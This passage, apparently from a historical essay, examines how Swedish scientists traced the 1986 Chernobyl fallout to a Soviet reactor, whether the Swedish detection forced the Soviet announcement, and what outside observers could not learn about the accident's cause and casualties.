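| 48 | 20% | 84% | 0.55 |
| 56 | 15% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 72 | 9% | 77% | 0.27 |
| 96 | 4% | 71% | 0.13 |

The alarm at Forsmark came about 56 hours after the explosion. An analyst who measured a ratio of 0.44 that morning could have dated the explosion to the night between Friday and Saturday. A 10 per cent error in the measured ratio shifts the estimate by only about three hours, and assuming an initial ratio of 2.0 instead of 2.3 shifts it by less than five.

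The caesium test has to come first, because dating the release from its iodine ratio depends on whether the source was a reactor or a bomb. A bomb makes all its iodine at once, so neither isotope has time to reach a balance between production and decay. The short-lived iodine-133 then starts out about 21 times as active as the iodine-131. The ratio would take more than five days to fall to 0.44, so the same measurement would put a bomb three days earlier than a reactor accident.

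The iodine ratio shows when the chain reaction ended, which is not necessarily when the radioactive material escaped. The destroyed reactor at Chernobyl kept releasing iodine for days, and all of it would have given the same date.

Comparing isotopes of two different elements would be a much less reliable way to date the accident. Jensen and Lindhe report that the ratio of tellurium-132 to iodine-131 was about five times as high in fallout that came down with rain as in dry fallout. Tellurium-132 has a half-life of 3.25 days, so an analyst who used this ratio to date the accident would have got dates almost two weeks apart from the wet and dry samples.

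The scientists had one estimate of the fallout's age that day. Finck writes in Strålskyddsnytt that when he arrived at SSI, Jan-Olof Snihs told him that Forsmark had found a mixture of radionuclides on the ground resembling a reactor release from 10 to 48 hours earlier. Finck does not say which radionuclides this was based on. The estimate was somewhat too recent, since by 12:30 the explosion was already 61 hours old. Still, it ruled out an old leak and put the release at the weekend, when nothing unusual had happened at Forsmark.

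### Where the air had come from

Evidence against a leak at Forsmark had accumulated all morning. By early afternoon, according to Strålskyddsnytt, Lars Wahlström had learned of raised readings in Finland and at the Oskarshamn nuclear plant as well as at Studsvik. The Kyiv Post reports that concentrations around Forsmark were similar in several directions, whereas a leak from one chimney should have left most of its fallout downwind. It also says that rainwater in a boat a few kilometres from the plant held more iodine than the entire reactor. That cannot be true, because the core of a large reactor contains thousands of petabecquerels of iodine. Perhaps the comparison was with the reactor's cooling water.

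To find the real source, FOA used back-trajectories calculated by SMHI, the meteorological institute. A back-trajectory is the path of a parcel of air traced backwards from where it was sampled. Suppose the air over Stockholm at eight in the morning is arriving from the south-east at 36 kilometres per hour. An hour earlier it was 36 kilometres to the south-east. The computer looks up the wind at that place and hour, moves the parcel back another step, and repeats this until it has covered two or three days. The speed in this example is realistic, since the cloud reached Öland, roughly 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, about 31 hours after the explosion, an average of a little over 30 kilometres per hour.

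SMHI's computer calculated these paths every morning and sent them to FOA automatically, as part of the system for detecting weapons tests. The scientists therefore already had the paths when they heard about Forsmark, which largely explains why they could report to SSI only 45 minutes later.

According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, that morning's air trajectories for Stockholm led back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. FOA could therefore exclude every Swedish reactor. It named five Soviet nuclear plants as possible sources: Ignalina in Lithuania, Rovno and Chernobyl in Ukraine, and Kursk and Novovoronezh in Russia. Kursk and Novovoronezh are east of the republics that the trajectories crossed, so the analysts had evidently allowed for a wide margin of error.

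Finck instead remembers the calculations pointing to the area of Estonia and Latvia, neither of which had a nuclear power station. SSI wrote its version about three months after the accident and Finck wrote his twenty years later, so SSI's list is probably the better record of what FOA concluded. But the two accounts are compatible if Finck was thinking of the last stretch of coast that the air had crossed.

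Suspicion first fell on Ignalina because, according to Jensen and Lindhe, it was much closer to Sweden. It lies about 650 kilometres from Stockholm, and Chernobyl about 1,150. At the speed the cloud had travelled to Öland, air would have taken about 19 hours from Ignalina and 34 from Chernobyl, both within Forsmark's range of 10 to 48 hours. Ignalina was a sensible first guess, since a nearer source needs a smaller release to explain the same readings, but the evidence did not rule out Chernobyl.

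Back-trajectories have two weaknesses. Small errors in the wind data add up, so if the direction is wrong by 10 degrees over 1,000 kilometres, the path ends up about 175 kilometres off. The analyst also has to assume a height for the air, because winds differ with height, and on 28 April nobody in Sweden knew how high the explosion had thrown the debris. Paatero and colleagues cite later calculations in which air that left Chernobyl at 2,000 metres reached south-western Finland three hours earlier than air that left at 1,500 metres.

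The analysts were also limited to reactors they already knew about, and better weather data would not have changed that, because a trajectory shows only where the air has travelled. A secret military reactor would have been missing from their five candidates.

### Christer Persson's fax

Christer Persson, a meteorologist at SMHI in Norrköping, made a second calculation after hearing about Forsmark on the lunchtime news. He told the Kyiv Post that he decided on his own to trace where the air had come from, using a research model that SMHI had recently installed and that was not part of his normal work. The model placed the source somewhere in the south-western Soviet Union. He couldn't reach SSI by telephone and eventually faxed the result.

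Persson felt confident until the Soviet authorities denied that there had been an accident. Then he began to worry that he had made a mistake and helped cause a serious political crisis. He had not told his superiors what he was doing. The Soviet Union, he said, "was not to be trifled with during the Cold War". The denials continued through the afternoon, and he learned only that evening that he had been right.

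The newspaper attributes the conclusion jointly to Persson's calculation and FOA's measurement, while SSI's report mentions only the automatic trajectories. Persson started at lunchtime and had trouble reaching anyone, so his fax may well have arrived after FOA had reported at about 13:00. If so, it was a useful confirmation, because a second model can reveal a mistake in the first. It would be less useful for revealing faulty wind data, since both calculations probably used the same weather observations.

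His unease was reasonable, and others were cautious too. At its first press conference, at 14:00, Forsmark still considered the situation unclear, and according to Finck the cause of the cloud was still not established at 15:40. A Soviet denial carried some weight at that point, because the Soviet authorities were in a position to know and the Swedes were inferring an accident from a filter and a weather map. But the caesium in the filter still had to be explained, and anyone who believed the denial had to suppose either that the wind calculations were badly wrong or that there was a reactor along the path that Moscow did not know about.

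That same year Persson published a fuller reconstruction, *The Chernobyl accident*, with the meteorologist Henning Rodhe and Lars-Erik De Geer of FOA. They combined weather data with radiation measurements and found that the cloud from the explosion had moved north-west and then north over the Baltic.

### Flights over the Baltic and the possibility of a satellite

Besides power stations, scientists had to consider satellites, because the Soviet Union had launched some that were powered by small nuclear reactors. One of them, Kosmos 954, had scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, and SSI had already prepared twice for such a satellite to come down over Sweden. Finding caesium-134 would not by itself rule out a satellite, since the debris would also come from a reactor, and it could fall anywhere, whatever the wind at ground level.

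The altitude of the fallout could help show whether it came from a satellite or a power station, because a satellite breaks up far above the weather, while smoke from a power station starts near the ground. At De Geer's request, the Air Force sent up Lansen jets to collect samples on the afternoon of 28 April. Each aircraft could carry air filters in capsules under its wings, which the pilot opened in flight. Pilots had flown at about 10,000 metres for weapons tests, but this time they did the main sampling at 300 metres, close to the limit of Soviet territorial waters, because the scientists expected a source on the ground. The pilots also scanned at different altitudes up to 12 kilometres, partly to exclude the remote possibility of a satellite, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection.

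That evening FOA's scientists took a spectrometer on their helicopter flight to Gotland. Finck writes that their readings rose when the helicopter climbed and fell when it descended towards the sea, so the radioactive material was in the air above them. They found the cloud between 200 and 1,000 metres above the sea, with the highest levels at around 700. This fits smoke that had drifted from a distant source on the ground, and would be hard to explain as debris sinking from space.

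The flights could also mislead. The jets sampled the air on six stretches between the sea off Norrtälje, north of Stockholm, and the sea east of Slite on Gotland. The readings fell towards the south, and those north-east of Gotland were about a tenth of those off the Stockholm archipelago, so the scientists concluded that the island had escaped the worst. In 1996 a reconstruction by SMHI showed that the centre of the cloud had probably been over southern Gotland that Monday, just beyond the end of the route.

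The Lansen filters and the helicopter flight did not contribute to what FOA reported at about 13:00. Scientists analysed the filters that evening, and the helicopter reached Gotland after Moscow's announcement. Staff of the geological survey, SGU, measured the gamma radiation on a roof in Uppsala with a spectrometer and told SSI in the afternoon that the raised level was not natural. Their measurement confirmed that the source was not radon, which FOA's filter had already shown.

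### Which plant, how severe and why

By early afternoon, FOA had all but proven that a reactor had produced the radioactive material. It thought the reactor was very likely in the Soviet Union, because the air had come from there and readings from several places counted against a Swedish source. FOA did not know which of the five power stations it was until Soviet television named Chernobyl at about 19:00 Swedish time.

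Better measurements in Sweden could have narrowed the list, though probably not to one plant that day. Ignalina and Kursk had graphite reactors of the same family as Chernobyl's, so the mixture of radionuclides would not have easily distinguished the three plants. Comparing when the cloud reached many stations might have helped more. But most of SSI's stations could report only by telephone, and at 14:30 the filter at Umeå, in the north, still showed no increase.

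The Swedes could tell even less about the severity of the accident. At 15:40 FOA measured the filter that had been collecting particles in Stockholm since 07:10. Compared with the weekend, iodine-131 had increased tenfold and caesium-137 two hundredfold. But a concentration measured in one place was not enough to work out how much the reactor had released. A modest release nearby could produce the same reading as an enormous one far away, and the scientists did not know the distance because they had not identified the plant. Rain along the route could also have removed an unknown share of the material.

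Evidence about the state of the core came later, from individual particles. *Initial observations of fallout from the reactor accident at Chernobyl* (Devell et al., 1986), a short paper in Nature, reported sixteen radionuclides that researchers at Studsvik had identified in air, grass and milk. The researchers also used an electron microscope to examine radioactive particles up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Some were nearly pure ruthenium, a metal that melts at well over 2,000 °C, and were round, as solidified droplets would be. From this, the researchers estimated that at least part of the core had reached about 2,500 °C. A cracked pipe or a leaking fuel rod would not explain such a temperature, so this was strong evidence that fuel had overheated catastrophically, though it did not show how much of the core was involved.

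The cause of the accident was the hardest thing to determine from Sweden. Scientists could infer some of the fuel's history from the radionuclides, but not that there had been a safety test or that operators had withdrawn control rods. In July 1986, *Cause and impact of Chernobyl accident still hazy*, an article in AIP's magazine Physics Today, described foreign reactor experts piecing together an explanation from sparse Soviet statements and published descriptions of the design, and said that no one really knew how the accident had happened.

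De Geer, Persson and Rodhe (2018), the three scientists who had reconstructed the cloud's path in 1986, proposed that the first of the two explosions was a nuclear one in a few of the fuel channels, which shot a jet of debris high into the air. In the usual account, a steam explosion came first. Part of their case rests on the ratio between two xenon isotopes, which Soviet scientists measured at Cherepovets, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Chernobyl, at the end of April 1986. According to Chemistry World, the ratio suggested that some of the xenon came from very recent fission and not from the stock that had built up in the reactor. The main trail of debris had gone west, so it was unclear how the xenon had reached Cherepovets. A jet that rose into different winds would explain it, but the three scientists present this as a hypothesis.

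## Did the Swedish detection force the Soviet announcement?

At about 15:00 Moscow time on 28 April, FOA told SSI that a Soviet reactor had probably failed. Six hours later, Soviet television announced the accident. Many people have concluded from this sequence that Sweden forced the announcement. A CIA research paper, *The Chernobyl' Accident: Social and Political Implications* (1987), describes an information blackout that lasted until international pressure produced "a grudging admission". Historians have since obtained part of the record of the Soviet leaders' discussions that day, and nobody in it mentions Sweden.

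There are two other explanations. Soviet leaders may have announced the accident because they expected foreigners to detect the fallout, although they had not yet heard from any. Or they may have planned to announce it anyway, for reasons unrelated to detection. The first would still be a forced disclosure, meaning an admission made because others already know or soon will. But in that case, the wind carrying fallout abroad would have contributed more to the announcement than Swedish diplomacy did.

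### The calls from the Swedish embassy

The Swedish diplomat told Schmemann of telephoning three Soviet agencies: the State Committee for Utilization of Atomic Energy, the Ministry of Electric Power and a three-year-old committee for safety in the nuclear industry. None offered an explanation. According to the Kyiv Post, the embassy told the Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. The authorities denied it, and did so again when the embassy repeated the message later in the afternoon. Greenwald writes of six hours of denials before the broadcast. If that is right, the denials began at about 15:00 Moscow time, just as FOA reached its conclusion.

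The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials' Misjudgment* (1986) reports that the Swedes asked whether any Soviet plant had leaked and the Soviet authorities said no, which is a stronger claim than saying they had no explanation. The energy ministry, at least, did have an explanation, because it had sent the Party leadership a report on the accident on Saturday. Whoever answered the telephone there may not have seen the report. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that same Monday that only a small circle of people knew about the accident.

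The enquiries therefore achieved nothing for hours. If Swedish pressure did force the announcement, something must have led the Soviet government to change its position between the last denial and 21:00. Some later accounts say it was a Swedish threat. Hushtyn (2021), in *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, an article for the Belarusian news site TUT.BY, writes that the Soviet Union reported the accident only after Sweden threatened to send an official request to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Chornobyl*, an article by the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, makes much the same claim.

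Neither article gives a source, and the accounts written closest to the events do not mention the threat. Schmemann leaves it out, although he had the diplomat's own description of the calls. It is also absent from the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's chronology that August, though a technical agency might not have known about it or thought it worth including.

The Soviet government's behaviour also counts against the story. If it had feared that Sweden would go to the IAEA, it had an obvious reason to notify the agency first. But an IAEA spokesman said that the agency heard nothing until 29 April, the day after the evening news broadcast. Andronik Petrosyants, who ran the atomic energy committee that the Swedish diplomat had telephoned, disputed this and told reporters that he had notified the agency immediately after learning of the accident. Both accounts can be true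 only if Petrosyants did not learn of the accident until the day after the broadcast.

It is also unclear what the threat would have added. No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to answer a Swedish complaint, and Sweden's energy minister was already complaining in public. Swedish diplomats may well have mentioned the IAEA in one of their calls, since it was the natural place to turn. But the claim that they made a threat, and that it persuaded the Soviet government to announce the accident, rests on articles written decades later.

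### What the Politburo said on 28 April

The Politburo held an extraordinary session that Monday, according to its record of the meeting (1986). Vladimir Dolgikh, the Central Committee secretary responsible for energy, reported first. He said that the fourth reactor was lost, that 130 people had radiation poisoning, and that the radioactive cloud had spread for 60 kilometres. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, immediately corrected him, saying that the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before, high in the atmosphere.

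Vilnius is nearly 500 kilometres from Chernobyl, on the way to the Baltic. Even Ryzhkov's information was out of date, since the cloud had reached the Swedish island of Öland early Sunday morning. But anyone in the room who knew the geography could see that the cloud was heading for other countries.

Later in the session Mikhail Gorbachev, the Party's general secretary, asked what they were going to do with the information. Dolgikh answered that they must first contain the source of the radiation. Gorbachev then said, "We should issue a statement quickly, we must not delay." Five others agreed with him in turn. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in Washington until that spring, pointed out only afterwards that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause excessive anxiety or panic. The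 members resolved to prepare and publish an announcement.

Whether Sweden could have influenced this decision depends on its timing, and the record does not give the hour. Dolgikh quoted radiation levels as of nine that morning, so the session began after 9:00 Moscow time. The table shows what had happened in Sweden by various points in the day.

| If the Politburo met (Moscow time) | What had happened in Sweden | Could Sweden have prompted the decision? |
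|---|---|---|
| Between 9:00 and 12:30 | Alarms at Forsmark, not yet public | Almost certainly not |
| Between 12:30 and 15:00 | Local radio had reported a suspected leak at Forsmark | Only if the leaders heard of it and guessed the real cause |
| After 15:00 | FOA had pointed to a Soviet reactor, and the embassy was making its enquiries | Yes |

The session most likely began in the morning. The next day's session began at 10:30, according to *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, an extract from the diary of Politburo member Vorotnikov (1986). The radiation figures also suggest an early start, because Dolgikh would probably have had newer ones by late afternoon.

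Dobrynin's remark is better evidence than the hour. He spoke of what the Americans would notice in the future, though they were further away than almost anyone else who might be affected. He probably would not have chosen that argument if he had known that Sweden had already found the fallout and was asking about it.

The record is incomplete. Rudolph Pikhoia, the first head of Russia's state archives after the Soviet collapse, published only excerpts from a "working copy" of the session in 2000. The National Security Archive, which translated the excerpts, calls them practically verbatim but adds that almost all such working copies remain secret. Someone may have mentioned Sweden in a passage that Pikhoia left out. Still, the excerpts cover the discussion of whether to make an announcement, where a speaker would most naturally have mentioned it.

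*Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej* (Dworaczek, 2020) uses Party documents to study the Soviet leadership's response. It reports that Gorbachev called the session on Saturday 26 April, two days before it met, after Ryzhkov telephoned him about the accident. The alarm at Forsmark therefore cannot have been the reason for the meeting. It also reports that early on Sunday afternoon the Central Committee received a report from Yuri Izrael, head of the state committee for meteorology and the environment. Izrael wrote that the wind had scattered radioactive isotopes in all directions and predicted that other countries would detect them.

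Izrael's report shows that, a day before Forsmark, the leadership already had reason to expect foreign detection. But the government stayed silent for another 30 hours or so after receiving the report, which makes it harder to argue that this expectation produced the announcement. The order of Monday's discussion also weakens that argument. Gorbachev and five colleagues had already supported a quick statement when Dobrynin mentioned the Americans, and none of the six gave foreign detection as a reason. They may have taken it for granted after Ryzhkov's remark about Vilnius, and they may also have had other reasons.

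### Would Moscow have announced it anyway?

In *Turning point at Chernobyl* (The Japan Times, 2006), an article for the accident's twentieth anniversary, Gorbachev claimed there had been a consensus in the Politburo that "we should openly deliver the information upon receiving it". He presented this as part of glasnost, his policy of greater openness.

His account has problems. He says the Politburo met on the morning of the explosion, but the National Security Archive describes Monday's session as the full Politburo's first discussion of the accident. The leaders also did not publish what they knew as soon as they learned it. Dworaczek writes that the commission at Chernobyl told Moscow at about 7:00 on Sunday how serious the situation was, but the announcement came 38 hours later and left out most of that information.

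But the record of 28 April gives his claim some support. When Gromyko suggested sending special information to friendly countries because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment, Gorbachev replied that they should inform the Soviet public first. The leadership had practical reasons to do so. The authorities had evacuated Pripyat and taken patients to Moscow. According to Yegor Ligachev, one of Gorbachev's senior colleagues, local Party leaders were already explaining to people what had happened. Even without the Swedish measurements, the news would have spread quickly beyond Chebrikov's small circle.

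Some Soviet officials also wanted to tell the public for its own protection. Geist's *Political Fallout* (2017), a study of the emergency response, describes a civil defence organisation that pushed to quickly inform people and move them out of danger, while the Communist Party and the KGB saw the accident as a threat. By Monday, however, the head of the KGB agreed with Gorbachev that the government should provide information.

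The CIA had heard that Gorbachev favoured prompt publication and met resistance in the Politburo, but its analysts warned that his supporters might have spread this story to clear him of blame. The published record shows nobody arguing against publication or outvoting him, though Dolgikh's answer about containing the source first could be a hint that the announcement should wait, and Gromyko was worried about the tone. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gorbachev had spoken first and Politburo members had good reason to echo the general secretary.

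The resistance could have come at another time, perhaps over the weekend, or in a part of the session that is still secret. Even so, an incomplete record made on the day is better evidence than a rumour that benefited Gorbachev. His proposal also fell well short of full disclosure. He wanted to tell people that there had been an explosion and that the government was dealing with the consequences. The four-sentence announcement that evening contained little more than this, and it replaced "explosion" with "accident".

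The Soviet record on accidents is the strongest objection to his later claim, and it led Christensen to call the statement "unprecedented". The day after the announcement, RFE/RL reported that Western observers thought Moscow might have said nothing if the radiation had not reached Scandinavia. They had no inside knowledge and were generalising from earlier Soviet behaviour, but that behaviour had been very consistent.

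### The decision, the hour and the wording

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the announcement as a single decision. Soviet leaders had to decide whether to say anything, when to say it and how much to say, and the Swedish detection may not have influenced all three equally.

Sweden's enquiries probably didn't affect the Soviet decision to announce the accident, because the Politburo seems to have made that decision before the Swedish embassy enquired. The prospect of detection probably did affect it, since Izrael had predicted detection and Dobrynin used it as an argument. The published excerpts don't show how much this mattered compared with the evacuees and the rumours in Ukraine.

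Sweden is more likely to have influenced the timing of the announcement than the decision to make it. The resolution in the working copy contains no deadline. Dworaczek, who also had an extract from the formal minutes, writes that the members chose to release the statement on that evening's television news, and the next day in the newspaper Izvestia and the local press in Ukraine. If they did agree on this during a morning session, the Swedish calls did not affect the timing either. But such minutes can be completed after a meeting. The extract includes the finished statement, which somebody had to draft, and officials may have added the broadcasting details at the same time, when the Swedes were already asking questions.

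The denials that afternoon fit either version. Even if Soviet leaders had already decided to make an announcement that evening, officials at the three agencies may not have known about it, or may have known and been unwilling to speak before the approved text was out. In a secretive bureaucracy, the leaders' decision would not have allowed lower officials to release the news early.

If the Swedes had found nothing on Monday, the Politburo would still have resolved to publish an announcement. But officials could have delayed it until the next day's session, when Dolgikh gave a fuller report, or until the fire was under control. On Monday, Dolgikh's initial instinct had been to deal with the reactor first. Swedish pressure may therefore have prevented a delay of one or several days. That would be a smaller achievement than forcing the Soviet government to confess, but even one day mattered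 because children were drinking milk contaminated with iodine-131.

Moscow chose to keep the announcement brief. The Swedish measurements made it pointless to deny that a reactor had failed, but they gave the government no reason to mention the evacuation, which nobody in Stockholm knew about. The Politburo's stated concern was panic at home, and the statement was presented as cautiously as it was worded. According to Dworaczek, it was the twenty-first item on the evening news. A Ukrainian newspaper printed it between football results and a report on a chess tournament, and Izvestia did not print it until 30 April.

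Moscow's messages to different audiences the next day are the clearest sign that foreign instruments affected what it said. Hushtyn recounts that Ryzhkov proposed separate messages for the Soviet public, for the socialist countries, and for Western Europe and North America. Dworaczek compared the text for foreign governments with the one for Soviet citizens and found them very similar, with one important difference. Moscow told only the foreign governments that radioactive material was spreading in several directions and that levels were above the permitted norms, though not high enough to require special protection. Soviet citizens were in much greater danger but, unlike those governments, could not measure the radiation themselves.

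Soviet allies learned a little more than the Swedes did, though only through personal contact. On the evening of 28 April the Polish deputy prime minister, Zbigniew Szałajda, reached Ryzhkov on a direct line. Ryzhkov admitted there had been an accident at a nuclear power station but could not or would not say more. Dworaczek gives no exact time for the call, so Ryzhkov may only have been confirming what was already on television.

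### Two accidents that crossed no border

If the prospect of foreign detection affected how the Soviet government acted in 1986, we would expect the government to have acted differently after accidents that left foreigners little to measure. Two such accidents are well documented.

The first was on 29 September 1957 at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. The cooling failed in a tank of liquid radioactive waste, which dried out, heated up and exploded. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city that served the plant did not appear on maps. Most of the radioactive material came down around the plant, and the rest formed a trail about 300 kilometres long to the north-east, all of it inside the Soviet Union. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 people away and told the public nothing about the cause.

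Outsiders knew only fragments of what had happened. The CIA collected reports of an explosion but did not publish them. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in New Scientist, evidently assuming that Western experts knew about it. Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish. Another émigré scientist, Lev Tumerman, then described driving in 1960 through an empty landscape where road signs told drivers not to stop. Medvedev later built his case from Soviet scientific papers about plants and animals in contaminated lakes and forests, which omitted the source of the contamination.

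Even in 1986, Schmemann could write only of a reported chemical reaction that may have killed people. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion in June 1989, nearly 32 years after it happened.

The other accident happened in Sverdlovsk, also in the Urals, in April 1979. A military laboratory released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Farm animals died in villages up to about 50 kilometres downwind, but the nearest foreign border was hundreds of kilometres away. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so explaining the accident honestly would also have meant admitting a breach of international law.

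In this case news of the outbreak got out within a year. Russian émigrés in West Germany published reports of an epidemic, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials acknowledged an anthrax outbreak but blamed infected meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people catch it from meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation to audiences in the United States and convinced some American scientists.

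Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the Party chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened, and at the meeting on 28 April 1986 he suggested closing the zone into which the Chernobyl cloud was spreading. After his admission, American and Russian researchers worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat would not easily explain.

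| Accident | What outsiders had | What Moscow said at first | Time until the admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | Rumours and intelligence reports, later an exile's article and clues in Soviet research papers | Nothing | Nearly 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Émigré reports and American suspicions within a year | Infected meat | 13 years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Radionuclides from a reactor, and wind calculations leading to the Soviet Union | Agencies had "no explanation" | Less than 3 days |

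The two older cases suggest that widespread knowledge of the Chernobyl accident within the Soviet Union would not necessarily have forced the government to disclose it. At Mayak, the government moved thousands of people and kept the reason secret for three decades. In Sverdlovsk, a large city, families buried their dead and hospitals treated the survivors, but the government still did not tell the truth.

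Sverdlovsk also shows that foreign suspicion was not enough. The Americans knew about the epidemic and had a good idea of its cause, but they had no air sample, and Moscow could blame infected meat. In 1986 the Swedes had radioactive material on a filter. The Soviet Union could have kept saying it knew nothing, but it had no similarly innocent explanation for caesium-134 in air arriving from its territory.

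Two cases cannot show that detection made the difference, because Chernobyl also differed from them in other ways. Mayak and the Sverdlovsk laboratory were secret military sites, and admitting either accident would have revealed a weapons programme, whereas Chernobyl was a civilian power station whose existence the government advertised. Neither Nikita Khrushchev, in power in 1957, nor Leonid Brezhnev, in power in 1979, had promised openness, but Gorbachev had, and he was the first to call for a quick statement on 28 April. The government that hid an accident at a plutonium plant under Khrushchev might therefore have announced one at a power station under Gorbachev even if no foreign country had detected it.

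A fairer comparison would be a serious accident at a civilian Soviet plant under Gorbachev, with the wind carrying the fallout into Siberia instead of abroad. No such case is known. Historians' sample is also skewed, because it leaves out any accident that the Soviet government kept secret for good.

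## What did outside detection fail to reveal?

By 29 April, Swedish measurements and the Soviet announcement had together established that a reactor at Chernobyl had failed. They did not show why it had failed, how many people the accident had hurt, or how much danger the surrounding population was in. Over the following weeks, foreigners tried to answer these questions using later Soviet statements, satellite pictures, telephone calls to Kiev and calculations based on the fallout. Several of their answers were badly wrong, and some of the most important facts stayed secret for about six years.

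### From two dead to nine

The second Soviet statement, on 29 April, admitted more than the four-sentence statement of the night before. It called the accident a disaster, put the death toll at two and acknowledged the evacuation. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster* reported that the statement described the damage as "the destruction of part of the structural elements of the building" that housed the reactor, and the radiation situation as stable.

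The Politburo heard a different account that morning. According to Vorotnikov, Dolgikh reported that the reactor was "practically destroyed", that the fuel was getting hotter and that over a hundred people with high radiation doses were in hospital. Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, warned that melting fuel could reach a pool of water under the reactor and cause another explosion.

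On 30 April TASS added that 197 people had gone to hospital and 49 had since left. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, an American television programme, read out the dispatch that evening. TASS also claimed that the chain reaction had stopped and that less radioactive material was escaping.

Soviet officials publicly discussed the risk of a second disaster only when they thought it had passed. On 11 May Yevgeny Velikhov, a senior physicist working on the accident, said that "until today, there existed the possibility of a catastrophe", because much of the fuel and graphite had remained overheated (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Plant Crisis Is Over, Soviets Report*). Foreign instruments could not have revealed this risk earlier, since they measured only what had already left the reactor.

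By then an IAEA delegation had visited Moscow. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, announced on 9 May that the Soviet Union would supply daily radiation readings from seven stations along its western border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says*. National authorities would receive the figures but not publish them. The readings would help neighbouring countries judge what radiation was heading towards them, but would be of little use for learning about conditions in the villages around the plant.

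Gorbachev finally spoke on television on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion. He gave the toll as nine dead and 299 people with radiation sickness, and drew a lesson about "discipline, order and organization". The Soviet delegation to Vienna quoted that lesson in August in the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), and the delegation's own explanation of the accident also stressed discipline.

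### How to put out a graphite fire

While TASS was describing a stable situation on 29 April, Soviet officials were asking foreigners how to put out a reactor fire. A Swedish diplomat in Moscow said they had contacted Stockholm directly rather than through the embassy, according to UPI's *Soviets ask Swedish help in extinguishing reactor fire* (1986). In Bonn, a Soviet diplomat visited the office of the German Atom Forum, an industry association, to ask the same question. An official at the Swedish nuclear inspectorate told Swedish radio that the reactor's graphite was probably burning. He had advised the Soviets to ask Britain, where a graphite reactor at Windscale had caught fire in 1957.

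Foreigners could infer from the requests that the core was probably on fire and that Soviet engineers were unsure how to put it out. The requests were better evidence than the official statements, because a government trying to play down an accident had no reason to invent such an embarrassing question.

Some foreigners then inferred too much. Soviet officials had also asked West German companies about robots for measuring contamination. James Schlesinger, a former head of both the CIA and the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the NewsHour, "If you need robots, you probably can't use human beings." He concluded that the Soviet claim to have people cleaning up at the plant was false. The radiation was extreme, as Schlesinger assumed, but people were working there anyway. The National Security Archive notes that the remote-controlled equipment failed almost at once and that soldiers took its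 place.

On the same programme, John Gittus, safety director of the British Atomic Energy Authority, recommended dropping sand on the fire from helicopters. In his notes from the previous day, Vorotnikov had already recorded a proposal to "continue dumping sand, boron and lead on the reactor". Without access to the site, even a specialist with good advice could not tell whether the Soviets needed it.

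### Two deaths or two thousand

On 29 April UPI quoted a woman in Kiev who had contacts among hospital and rescue staff. She said 80 people had died at once and about 2,000 on the way to hospital, and that the dead lay in a village where the authorities normally buried radioactive waste. A spokeswoman for the hospital she named denied that it was treating anyone from the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Secrecy Blamed for Exaggerated American Reports on Chernobyl Disaster*, most news agencies treated the figure as unconfirmed, and the Associated Press did not use it. On 2 May a New York Post headline raised the number to 15,000.

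American officials also rejected the Soviet figure. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, told a Senate committee that it was "preposterous". The same word appears in an intelligence memo, which attributes this opinion to "the entire intelligence community". Analysts guessed in the memo that about 100 people had been in the immediate vicinity of the reactor. The National Security Archive, which published the memo, points out that two people did die on the first day. According to the Soviet delegation's report, 176 operating and maintenance staff were at the four reactors that night, and another 268 people were building two more nearby.

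The memo also exaggerated the agreement among American analysts. A spokesman for the Environmental Protection Agency, which led the government task force, said intelligence officials had seen "absolutely no reason to dismiss" the Soviet figure. An intelligence paper of 29 April, the Reagan Library's *Implications of the Chernobyl Disaster* (1986), called the immediate effects "still far from clear". That was the most accurate American assessment, but Adelman's remark got more attention, although one official said anonymously that he had no special information.

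After three days of Soviet silence and denials, people had good reason to distrust the number, but distrusting it did not help them find the right one, and it led some to reject true statements. Senator Patrick Leahy called the claim that the chain reaction had stopped "a blatant lie". Gittus, who also thought the Soviets were lying about the scale of the accident, explained on the same programme that the chain reaction would have ended at the start. Decaying radionuclides kept the fuel hot afterwards.

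The early figure of two deaths was true but gave a poor idea of the harm. Except at extremely high doses, radiation takes weeks to kill, and by July the official toll had reached 28. The number of patients with high doses would have been a better early indicator, but foreigners did not have that number, while the Politburo did.

Gittus tried to use fallout measurements from Western Europe to estimate how many people had died. He thought the number was in the tens, perhaps hundreds, depending on how well the evacuation had gone. He had to estimate how much the reactor had released, what dose this produced near the plant, and how many people had been there and for how long. The European measurements could help him estimate the size of the release, but not where people had been.

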